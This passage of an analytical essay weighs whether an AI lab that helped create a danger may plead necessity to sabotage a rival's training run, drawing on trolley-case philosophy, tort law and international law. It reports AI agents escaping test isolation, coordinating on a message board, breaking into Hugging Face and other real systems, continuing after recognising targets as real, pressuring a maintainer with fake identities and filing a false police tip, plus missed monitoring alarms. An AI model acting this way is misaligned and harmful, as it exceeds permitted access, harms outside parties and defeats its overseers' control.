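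Some philosophers are not satisfied with this. Deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they produce a better outcome, mostly agree that nobody may kill one person to stop someone else from killing five. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* (2021) reports that they are divided over whether a person should violate a few rights to avoid violating more of them himself, and argues that he should. On that view, the repentant surgeon has a much better case for operating.

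The usual explanation of why I may not kill one person to stop you from killing five is that the rule against killing gives each of us a reason not to kill, rather than a reason to reduce the number of killings. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, points out that this does not settle whether I may kill one person when I would otherwise be the killer of the five. She denies that I may break the rule once to reduce my own total, and proposes that the rule is relative to the time as well as to the person. The surgeon must therefore not kill now, whatever he did earlier. Steuwer, in *Constraints, You, and Your Victims*, reaches the same verdict by looking at the relation between a person and each of his would-be victims. This seems a natural explanation of the surgeon's case, because his relation to the young man is the same whether or not he has poisoned anyone else.

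Kamm's *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2013) makes the timing less puzzling. It discusses Philippa Foot's example of a runaway trolley heading for five people, which the driver can steer onto a side track where it will kill one. Kamm agrees that he may steer. But she thinks he may not save the five by toppling a fat man off a bridge into the trolley's path, or by setting off a bomb that stops the trolley and kills a bystander, even though he will otherwise kill the five himself. How the one person dies therefore matters more than who would otherwise have killed the five. By the same reasoning, Thomson's second surgeon may not cut anyone up either, so the two surgeons are in the same position. This is harsh on the second surgeon, who would have no permissible way to avoid poisoning five people.

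### No more than a bystander may do, and perhaps no less

Kamm sums up the idea in what she calls a strong claim, that someone who will otherwise unjustly kill a greater number of innocent people does not, for that reason alone, have any special permission to kill fewer. She limits the claim to greater numbers because of a case in which a trolley has stopped at a crossroads and must go left and kill Jim or right and kill Joe. The driver may toss a coin, but a bystander who sees a trolley already heading for Joe should not toss a coin to decide whether to send it towards Jim.

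The young man's case does not support forfeiture, because he is protected from every surgeon, including one who has never harmed a patient, and not just from the poisoner. A supporter of forfeiture needs a case in which any passer-by may act but the person who caused the danger may not. The barn is supposed to be such a case, since a stranger with a digger could knock it down and plead necessity.

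Kamm describes a driver who is thrown from his trolley and lands beside a switch. He no longer controls the trolley, so he is choosing between killing one person and letting five die, as a bystander would be. She thinks he may turn the trolley, though he set it moving. Her driver is not at fault, since his brakes failed, so the example does not settle what a culpable person may do. But if he had been drunk and had ignored a warning about the brakes, a sober passer-by who reached the switch at the same moment would be permitted to turn the trolley. It would be strange to say that the driver was not, since the same five people would live and the same one would die whoever pulled the lever.

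Still, a person's earlier actions can sometimes take away a permission that others have. In one of Thomson's examples, a mayor has put picnic tables on a disused track and guaranteed hospital patients that no trolley will ever come down it. One patient is eating lunch there when a trolley threatens five workmen on the main line, and the mayor is at the switch. Thomson thinks he plainly may not divert the trolley, because the patient relied on his promise. She was surprised that some people disagree.

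If she is right, a bystander who promised nothing could turn the trolley, but the mayor could not. The mayor's position differs from the builder's, however, because his guarantee gave the patient a right against him in particular. The builder's carelessness wronged the barn's owner by putting the barn at risk, but it did not give the owner a new right against the builder in particular that he not knock it down. By the same reasoning, Lab A's years of racing would restrict it less than a promise to Lab B not to interfere with its systems, perhaps made in a research-sharing contract.

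### What the villagers have lost

The duty to avert a danger could not justify what the surgeon did, so the builder needs another justification for destroying the barn. The obvious one is that people in the village will otherwise burn. In a similar example from Kamm, she may take your car without your permission to get someone to hospital, whether she has a duty to take him or simply chooses to. His need to be saved overrides your right to the car.

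From there we can construct an argument on behalf of the people in danger:

1. The villagers' need would justify a stranger in knocking down the barn.
2. They had nothing to do with the fire, so they have done nothing to weaken that justification.
3. If the builder is the only person who can act, barring him from acting leaves them to burn.
4. So the bar makes them suffer for something he did.

This argument depends on the same idea as the verdict against the surgeon. If permission to harm one person for the sake of others comes from the others' need, past wrongdoing cannot strengthen that permission, but then it is hard to see how wrongdoing could weaken it either.

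One possible reply is that nobody has a right to have other people break the law for him, so the bar deprives the villagers of nothing they were entitled to. The villagers may have no such right against a stranger, but they do have a claim against the builder, who has to take reasonable steps to deal with the fire. The argument also doesn't require them to have a right to the demolition. It requires only that their need makes the demolition permissible for the builder, as it would for the stranger.

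Another reply is that the barn's owner is equally innocent and should not have to pay for the builder's carelessness. That is true, but he would have lost his barn just the same if a stranger had knocked it down to stop the fire, and he would have had to accept that. He can fairly resent bearing the loss while the person who started the fire bears none, but the builder can put that right by compensating him afterwards.

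A supporter of the bar could also reply that future villagers are innocent too. If the bar made people so careful that it prevented more deaths than it caused, the villagers as a group might have chosen it before anyone knew whose village would burn. This reply is better than the others, but it works only if the bar deters people whom punishment for starting the fire would not, which seemed doubtful in the builder's case. And if the danger would kill everyone, enforcing the bar protects nobody, because there would be no later villagers to benefit.

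Finally, the bar may do no harm if somebody else can carry out the rescue. If a neighbour also has a digger, the villagers lose nothing when the builder stands back, and the barn's owner may prefer to deal with the neighbour. This suggests a milder rule, under which the person who caused the danger should let others take over when they are able and willing. Lab A would then have to let a government act first, but it could go ahead in the case we have assumed, where no government will act in time.

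### How many people it takes

Most people find a bar on the builder easier to accept if the fire threatens one empty cottage than if it threatens a hundred families. Moderate deontologists take a similar view of killing. According to a philosopher on AskPhilosophers, a site where members of the public put questions to philosophers, they think that killing an innocent person is normally wrong even if it would save more lives, but permissible if it would save enough, perhaps a hundred or a thousand.

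Suppose, for illustration, that a stranger may kill one innocent person if that is the only way to save at least 1,000 others. A moderate supporter of forfeiture could say that whoever caused the danger must meet a higher threshold, such as saving 10,000. If 5,000 people were in danger, the stranger could act but the person responsible could not. If 20,000 were in danger, either could. The higher threshold would therefore lead to more deaths only when the number of people in danger fell between the two thresholds.

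Lab A would also be doing something far less serious than killing. It would be breaking into computers and destroying a competitor's work, and a stranger may do that sort of thing to save a single life. Even if the lab needed a thousand times as many lives to be at stake because it had helped cause the danger, a threat to everyone alive would easily meet that requirement. The bar could therefore hold only if no number of lives were enough to lift it.

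Some people think that no number of lives can justify killing. Moderates think a large enough number can, and another article by Johnson discusses the well-known worry that their view collapses into consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. If saving 1,000 lives can justify killing, it is not obvious why saving 999 cannot, or why the numbers did not count all along. But it would be odd to use this worry to defend an absolute bar on necessity, because the defence already depends on how much harm an act prevents. Courts weigh saving the village against destroying the barn before they consider the defendant's past conduct.

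The bar in Article 25 is absolute and applies whether the state is trying to save twenty people or twenty million. A state whose conduct is wrongful must pay, and must also stop the conduct if it is still going on. If it had diverted a river in breach of a treaty to keep a flood away from a city, it would have to let the water back in.

The drafters' worry about abuse is a practical reason to avoid a sliding scale. It applies to AI companies too, since they can claim a risk of extinction where other defendants can claim only a danger to a village. If the rule relaxed as the number of people at risk grew, it would most favour whoever made the most alarming claim. But the remedy, as with the worry about bad judgment, is to demand stronger evidence for larger claims.

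### Who should bear the cost

On 27 November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm came in. By the time the crew finished, at about ten that night, the wind was blowing at fifty miles an hour. The captain signalled for a tug, but none could come. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they frayed, while the waves threw the ship against the dock. The dock's owners sued for $1,200.

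In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld a jury's award of $500 against a shipowner for damage to a dock, even though prudent seamanship required the crew to stay tied up. Writing for the majority, Justice O'Brien reasoned that the crew had deliberately saved the ship in a way that damaged the dock. He compared them to a starving man who may take the food he needs but should pay for it when he is able to.

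The shipowner had not caused the storm and had done nothing wrong by staying at the dock. If he had to pay for the damage, someone who does the same in an emergency of his own making should pay at least as much. The owners in *Surocco* got no compensation, but Geary was saving other people's property rather than his own.

A court that has heard how the danger arose has good reason to make Lab A pay, even though Lab A would argue that, like Geary, it acted to save everyone and so owes nothing. It makes sense to spare a public-spirited rescuer the cost because he did not cause the danger, and that reason does not apply to someone who helped to create it.

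Between states, Article 27(b) provides that pleading necessity does not settle "the question of compensation for any material loss caused by the act". The International Law Commission explains that without the possibility of compensation, a state could shift the cost of defending its own interests onto an innocent third state. In the Danube case, Hungary accepted that necessity would not free it from its duty to compensate its partner. The Commission did not say when compensation is due or how much, leaving the states concerned to agree on that. It also limited the provision to material loss, which is narrower than the full reparation a state owes for a wrongful act.

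Under Article 27(a), the obligation revives as soon as the emergency ends, or in part if it eases gradually. Under a comparable rule, Lab A could keep Lab B's systems switched off only until the dangerous run was no longer possible, and could not keep B out of the market after that.

Article 25 could have required compensation instead of imposing the contribution bar. The Commission calls compensation "a proper condition, in certain cases, for allowing" a state to rely on one of the six circumstances. Under such a rule, a state that had helped cause an emergency could have acted to end it, and its contribution would have affected how much it had to pay. Argentina's arbitrators could have set the amount according to the size of its contribution, whereas Article 25 required them to accept or reject the plea.

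Compensation is less straightforward when the person who suffers the loss is partly to blame. The barn's owner is innocent, but Lab B planned a run that endangered everyone. An attacker has no claim to compensation for injuries others inflict to stop him, and B's owners may have none for the lost project. B's customers and junior staff have a better claim, as might B itself if Lab A had goaded it into the run.

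Paying afterwards may not be enough, because the person responsible can sometimes take the loss himself. In a 2008 article that Kamm discusses, Thomson adds a third option to the trolley case, turning the trolley onto oneself. A bystander does not have to sacrifice his own life, though Thomson now thinks he may not sacrifice the one person on the side track either. She thinks the driver, who would otherwise kill the five, has a duty to turn the trolley onto himself.

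Suppose the barn is worth £20,000 and the builder's digger £50,000. He could stop the fire by knocking down the barn, or by driving the digger into a gap in a wall and leaving it there to burn. A stranger who owned the digger could reasonably knock down the barn, which is the smaller loss. The builder should give up the digger, even though that destroys £30,000 more. There must be some limit, since nobody would expect him to die to save a barn, but it is hard to say where it is.

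The law can take account of this without a special rule about self-created emergencies. Necessity requires that there was no reasonable lawful alternative, and what counts as reasonable can depend on who caused the danger. The builder was free to destroy his own digger. A court could say that this was too much to ask of the stranger but not of the builder, and reject the builder's plea because he had a reasonable lawful alternative.

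Kamm doubts that refusing to bear a loss makes it wrong to impose it on somebody else. If a small tax on the rich would save many lives, a government should tax the richest first. But if it wrongly spares them, she thinks, that alone does not make it wrong to tax people who are merely rich. By this reasoning, the builder should still save the village even if he selfishly keeps his digger. He would be wrong to sacrifice the barn instead of the digger, but it would be worse to sacrifice neither.

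The most obvious sacrifice for Lab A is to halt its own work. It could also offer Lab B money, computers or a share of its profits to give up the run, and it should be prepared to offer far more than a company with no part in the danger would. Its directors might object that they must protect the shareholders' money. Kamm thinks that someone who would otherwise kill people may be permitted to spend his wealth on saving them even if this seriously deprives his family, even though a bystander may not be. If the same is true of companies, Lab A's directors could impose losses on their shareholders that the directors of an uninvolved company could not.

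## The AI developers' part in creating the danger

So far we have assumed that Lab A helped create the danger. It "raced for years", and what it should give up before touching Lab B's systems depends on how much that racing contributed to the danger. The real companies have left a record that we can check against the tests in international law and criminal law. It includes founding statements, product launches, resignation posts and, since July 2026, reports on break-ins by the companies' own AI systems.

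Critics tend to lump together three ways a company can contribute to the danger. It can make AI more capable, which gives everyone, including Lab B, more powerful technology to build on. It can make its rivals hurry. Or it can build a particular system that does harm. Only the first two can help explain Lab B's training run. When a developer's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) break into another company, they don't bring Lab B's run any closer. Robinson's point about the muffler applies here, that fault has to relate to a particular result. The break-ins matter more for a different emergency, in which a developer loses control of its own AI and pleads necessity for whatever it does to stop that AI. They are also evidence of how careful a company is and of what it knew afterwards.

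### What the founders feared

OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Its founders expected AI eventually to match people at almost every intellectual task. OpenAI (2015) wrote that it was hard to fathom how much good such AI could do, and equally hard to imagine how much it "could damage society if built or used incorrectly". Because nobody could predict when such AI would come within reach, the founders wanted there to be a leading research institution by then that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. They meant to publish their research and share any patents with the world. They also wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as possible", though the copy of the announcement that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* has "as is possible safely".

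The founders had a more competitive reason too. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email that came out years later in a lawsuit between them, that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI therefore began partly as an attempt to overtake a rival that its founders did not trust. By 2018 they were worried about where this could lead. In the charter OpenAI published that year, it feared that the last stage of development might become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do most things a person can.)

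Several former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why. They thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and were not confident that it would go well. They said that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave reliably, and that rapid progress might set off "competitive races that could lead corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems". Lab B in this report's hypothetical, set three years later, fits that description.

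So neither company can say that the danger took it by surprise. They would say that they started because of it.

### Making AI more capable

Anthropic acknowledges that its founders helped develop the technology. In the mid-2010s, some of them noticed that larger AI systems were consistently smarter. In 2019, while still at OpenAI, several of them made this idea precise in scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as its size and training data increase. Partly because of those results, the same team led the work on GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model.

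A scaling law does nothing by itself, but anyone with enough money could learn from it that buying more computers would produce a better model. This made training larger models less of a gamble and more like an investment. Google's researchers had already made the other main contribution in 2017, when they published the transformer, the design on which GPT-3 and most later language models rely. If Lab B starts a huge training run, it will be using methods that came out of Google and that OpenAI's staff, including Anthropic's future founders, showed to work.

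The companies have differed in how much of their work they shared. OpenAI set out to publish its research. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish its work on capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. Meta shared the most, letting people download the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained model. Secrecy limits what rivals can copy, but a company that sells a product still reveals that it works.

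Why, then, should people who feared the technology build it? Anthropic's answer is that the safety research worth doing requires "frontier" models, for several reasons:

- Many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on a written set of principles.
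- Researchers need to see how safety methods and a model's behaviour change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who have large models can produce convincing evidence of it.

Anthropic conceded that this creates a dilemma, because safety research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on outdated systems.

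The argument shows that safety researchers need access to frontier models, but access does not always require building and selling them. Anthropic would reply that someone also has to put the research into real products quickly, and that an outsider cannot do that. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, objects that Anthropic never discusses the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom stand to gain from going faster, or how its actions will affect other labs. The second omission is the one that matters for contribution, because a lab that joins the frontier to make it safer also becomes another competitor that other labs have to worry about.

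### Making rivals hurry

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. Within a few weeks of ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In February 2023 Google announced its chatbot Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". That April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind.

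ChatGPT plainly made Google release a product sooner, and one company's effect on another is rarely so clear. It is harder to show that Google's response also made more capable models arrive sooner, but it would be surprising if merging its AI laboratories and making AI its first priority had no such effect.

OpenAI may not have foreseen this when it released ChatGPT, which it called a research preview. Its staff have said that the public's response astonished them. But when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI described an "acceleration risk", meaning that the launch might start a race, lower safety standards and bring dangerous AI sooner. It had asked forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect competitors, and it gave the risk as one reason for spending eight months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the release. That was more care than the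 law usually expects for a product launch. OpenAI's description of the risk is also written proof that it knew its launches could make others hurry.

Anthropic's record at this point was better. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023, according to Anthropic, the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, and it began deploying the model. The delay probably hurt the company somewhat and spared the field an earlier shock. But it lasted only until competitors had caught up, so it depended on their restraint as well as Anthropic's.

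OpenAI also came under pressure from its competitors, and by the end of 2025 each company could truthfully say that it was responding to the others. In January of that year, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model cheaply, Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. At the end of the year, the Wall Street Journal reported that he had declared a code red because Google was catching up.

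In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, counts a company as racing if it does something that would be bad for others because it believes this will help it win and that the world is better off if it wins than if someone else does. Under this definition, a company can race without making others hurry, because the test is what it believes about its own action. It can also make others hurry without racing, as OpenAI may have done with ChatGPT. The definition is therefore relevant to whether a company is at fault, but it does not settle whether the company helped cause the danger.

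Saunders also says that a careful racer would write down in advance the conditions under which it would stop, find out how close its competitors are, compare the harm of their winning with the risks of racing, and seriously try alternatives, starting with negotiation. These principles help define negligence in an industry with few settled standards. Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on teams trying to keep powerful AI under control, and saw no serious attempt there to follow them. On reflection, he gave the company partial credit for one attempt at an alternative, which went nowhere. He thought the promise to help a competitor that was ahead was mostly unrealistic. He wrote this after resigning and losing trust in OpenAI's leaders, so a court would want to hear their side, but his criticisms are specific enough for them to answer.

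Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collected similar statements that current and former lab staff made in September 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, though he thought Anthropic was trying its best.

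Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent is far above the one in 1,000 chance of doom that Saunders thinks is probably too high for a company to accept. But Hubinger was estimating the danger from AI in general, whoever builds it, while Saunders was thinking of a single decision, such as whether to run a test. To call Anthropic reckless based on Hubinger's estimate, one would need to know how much of the danger Anthropic adds, and the company might claim that it reduces the danger.

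### Agents that broke into other companies

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. The company intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

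OpenAI was slow to discover that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July and disclosed it publicly a day later.

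Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, so fault depends on whether somebody should have foreseen the attack. The company's own account is the best evidence against OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet as early as late May. Axios adds that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected service, which also wiped the message board, and the evaluations resumed. The people handling the repair did not know what the message board meant.

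OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it used this software on much of its training but not on these evaluations. It estimated that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that its models could become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT. The tests were meant to measure what a model can do without such protections, so there was a reason to leave them off, but their absence made isolation more important. There was no similar reason to leave off the monitoring.

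In its technical report, the company said that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying post, it said they "should have", which comes close to admitting negligence. The reference to hindsight softens this somewhat, because an ignored alarm looks more important after a disaster, as Paddeu and Waibel pointed out when they criticised tribunals.

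METR is independent of OpenAI and took no payment for the work, but its findings do not settle the question of fault. Its investigators examined the agents' behaviour over about a week in July, not the earlier warnings or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, and the volume of material forced the investigators to rely on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" for much of the analysis. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators described the episode as a major warning shot. If the attack surprised someone who studies these risks, OpenAI may not have been careless in failing to foresee it, although that investigator, as an outsider, had not seen the alarm of 27 June.

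California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes the harshest view. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", since OpenAI chose a flawed environment for testing models it knew to be dangerous. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents in more than 80 incidents, of which it had made 27 public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI complains that the suit appears to single it out, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026).

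After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three of its models had got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected to the internet because of a mistake between Anthropic and an outside partner that ran the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what each model did.

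| Model | Outcome for outsiders | What the model did once there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Harmful software that it published ran on 15 real systems, and gave it access to a security company's infrastructure | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation, and carried on |
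| An internal research model | It broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic argued that its case was quite different from OpenAI's because its models had used access that was left open, whereas OpenAI's had broken out, and because it had found the incidents itself before any victim complained. It attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and only secondarily to the models' behaviour, and was cautiously encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped. It also admitted that checking the internet connection beforehand, or watching the tests in real time, would have helped it find the problem sooner.

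Later findings make that comparison less flattering. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, that the company's first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Then the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on a test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and invented fake identities to pressure its maintainer. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the attempt failed, but that the model carried on after the testers told it that the target was a real person with no part in the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with at most 13 per cent for three other models. This suggests that a misleading prompt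 was not the only cause.

Anthropic has since reported lesser intrusions on American government websites. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* also describes a model that sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. Meta, too, has said that its models hacked real systems during testing.

### The developers' case

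The companies can point to a good deal in their favour. They have funded much of the research that any hope of controlling AI now depends on, including methods for training models on human feedback and for studying their inner workings. Anthropic has planned for several scenarios. If safety turns out to be easy, its research will speed up the benefits, and if it is hard but possible, the research may prevent a catastrophe. If it is impossible, Anthropic says its role is to gather the evidence and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions can stop dangerous AI from being built.

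Safety research offsets a developer's contribution to the danger only to the extent that it made the danger smaller. Suppose the builder who parked in the long grass had spent every weekend for years clearing dry brush around the village. If the cleared ground slowed the fire, his net contribution to the danger was smaller. If the fire went round it, his work is only evidence that he cared, which helps him against a charge of recklessness but doesn't change the fact that he caused the fire. Similarly, safety research reduces a developer's net contribution when rivals adopt the methods and their models become safer too. Where it has only made the company's own products easier to sell, it may have added to the danger. Anthropic acknowledges that people have long argued about this in the case of training on human feedback, and maintains that it was safety research.

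The developers also warned people. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Few industries have given the public such a warning about their own product. After the break-ins, OpenAI invited outside investigators onto its premises and gave them over a thousand transcripts, and Anthropic told two organisations about intrusions they had not noticed. These disclosures suggest that the companies were not trying only to protect themselves.

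The developers' influence on policy is harder to judge. Anthropic (2026) has proposed legal obligations for companies that build the most capable models, including tests for catastrophic risks. It also publishes its security and alignment goals, which makes it easier to hold the company to them. Saunders credits OpenAI with a commitment not to release systems in its two highest risk categories unless it could first reduce the danger, though he and several colleagues had to argue for it. Axios reports that OpenAI is also working on a formal policy for reporting serious incidents, which no government yet requires of it. But the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. If he is right, OpenAI can hardly blame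 the danger on a lack of regulation that it helped to cause.

Finally, building a powerful model was lawful, as were publishing the transformer and releasing ChatGPT before Google was ready. But under Article 25 lawful conduct can count as a contribution, and a person can be negligent while doing something the law permits. Still, a company that followed every rule and asked for stricter ones is very different from the grand schemer.

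A company's warnings are evidence of good faith, but they also show that it knew of the danger. The International Court of Justice held Hungary's knowledge of the environmental risks against it, along with its decision to speed up the works on the Danube. A critic could similarly read OpenAI's statements of 2015, 2018 and 2023 as evidence that the company described the danger accurately and then sped up its work.

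### Who contributed, and who was at fault

OpenAI has the weakest position. It did much to advance capabilities and speed up its rivals, and it wrote down its fears about both. If any substantial contribution rules out the defence, OpenAI cannot use it, unless the number of other contributors makes its share look small. If the rule requires recklessness, the critic must show that OpenAI knowingly took an unreasonable risk. Unreasonableness is the harder part to prove, because OpenAI's founders thought that somebody would build AGI whatever they did. If that was true, their risk may have been worth taking.

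Negligence is simpler to assess in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had several warnings and did not switch on a monitor it had. A New York court would need to find only some fault, and probably would. Under the Model Penal Code, the failure would have to be a gross departure from reasonable care. OpenAI could dispute that, because it had tested the isolation and the agents got through it using flaws nobody knew about. Recklessness would be harder to prove, because it usually requires a person who was aware of the risk. At OpenAI, the team that saw the message board in May and the people who repaired the system in July each knew only part of what had happened.

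After July 2026 everyone at OpenAI knew what its agents could do, so a court would judge later failures more strictly. California's complaint describes one such failure on 20 September, when an agent escaped during a training run. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for another two hours before anyone stepped in. Under Alvarez-Jimenez's test for governments, an honest mistake is excusable but persisting in a known one is not, so episodes like this would matter most. In OpenAI's favour, it had paused some of its training after the summer's attack, at considerable cost.

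Anthropic's case is stronger on fault than on causation. Its founders' work on scaling was as important as anything OpenAI did later, although they did it as OpenAI's employees, and a court might not attribute it to a company that did not yet exist. Since 2021 Anthropic has held back one model, kept its methods private and explained its reasons. This conduct would not save it under the approach of the *Impregilo* tribunal, for which "well-intended but ill-conceived policies" were enough to rule out the defence. If the test is fault, Anthropic has a respectable justification for entering the race, provided its argument about frontier research is sound, and a weaker one for staying in it at full speed when its own staff say that they have no plan for controlling what comes next. The Canadian rule would probably not bar the defence, because although Anthropic foresaw a reckless competitor, it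 planned to respond by raising the alarm, which is legal.

Anthropic's staff apparently received no alarm about the break-ins, because nobody was watching the tests closely enough, and the earliest incident went undiscovered for about seven months. This was a more ordinary kind of carelessness than OpenAI's. It harmed people outside the company, but it is hard to see how it would bear on Lab B's run.

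Google's contribution began earliest, with the transformer, and it had the longest lead. Its best argument is that it was holding back a chatbot in 2022 until competition from OpenAI forced it to act. Someone frightened into hurrying is less to blame than whoever frightened them, but Google chose how fast to respond, and by 2025 it was frightening others. The break-ins described here did not involve its models, so the case against it rests on its role in advancing capabilities and in driving competition.

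Meta gave away powerful models, and its agents have also hacked real systems, yet for years its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. If the rule depended only on what a company actually foresaw, Meta could plead necessity more easily than Anthropic, and lawyers would advise every developer to stop publishing warnings. A negligence standard avoids this because it depends on what a company should have noticed. Meta could hardly claim it had no reason to notice the danger once several of its competitors had described it in writing.

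## Many contributors, and the claim that someone else would have done it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can each point at the other three. If a critic says that one of them helped create the danger, it can answer that the danger would have come without it. Sam Altman's 2015 email to Elon Musk rested on a similar thought. As a reply to the contribution bar, the replaceability argument runs like this:

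1. The technology was coming anyway.
2. If this developer had never existed, it would have come at almost the same time.
3. A contribution that changes the outcome so little is not substantial.
4. So the developer's contribution was not substantial, and the bar should not apply.

The word "substantial" comes from the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 25. A company cannot rely on that commentary directly, but a New York judge deciding whether a developer "occasioned" an emergency would probably hear the same argument.

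### Coming anyway, but when?

Good evidence supports Premise 1. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all built conversational models by the end of 2022, so it is hard to believe that any one of them was indispensable. But they were building on one another's work, so without one of them the others might have been slower.

The premise also leaves out timing, which matters because the emergency is that a system will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Suppose a river floods a town every April, and the townspeople stack sandbags in March. Someone who opens the sluice in February can truthfully say that the water was coming anyway, but the flood now comes before the sandbags are in place.

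Premise 2 is about the date, and it is much harder to check. If OpenAI had never existed, many of its researchers would have worked somewhere else, perhaps at Google, and might have made Google faster. But Google might not have hurried without a rival, since its "code red" came after ChatGPT. Both accounts are plausible, and nobody can rerun the last ten years to test them. Even if we were confident that OpenAI had moved the date by, say, three months, we couldn't tell whether that was a small change without knowing how long researchers need to learn to control such systems. Three months hardly matter if they need another twenty years, but would have been enough if they need ten weeks.

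Even if the developer is right about both premises, the argument still depends on premise 3, which is the weakest.

### Two fires and four labs

Lawyers usually test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. This works for the builder who parked in the long grass, because without his hot exhaust there would have been no fire. But suppose another careless builder's van starts a second fire at the far end of the field. The fires merge and move towards the village, and either alone would have been big enough to threaten it. If "but for" were the only test, neither builder would count as having helped to cause the danger, because it would have existed without him.

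The case is different if the other builder meant to park there, saw that the place was taken and drove on. Then only one man lit a fire, whatever would have happened otherwise. "Someone else would have done it" often refers to a company that nobody founded or a model that nobody trained, and a hypothetical contributor does not make a real one's contribution any smaller. In *Surocco*, the fact that the fire would have destroyed the house anyway helped Geary, but it affected how much the owners had lost, not whether he had blown the house up.

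Frontier developers have actual competitors as well as hypothetical ones, so the merged fires are the fairer comparison. Suppose that four labs, A, B, C and D, could race to build a dangerous system. If at most one of them raced, development would be slow and the system would arrive in 2045, ten years after researchers had learned to control it. If two or more raced, it would arrive in 2030. All four race, and in 2030 Lab B is about to start the run.

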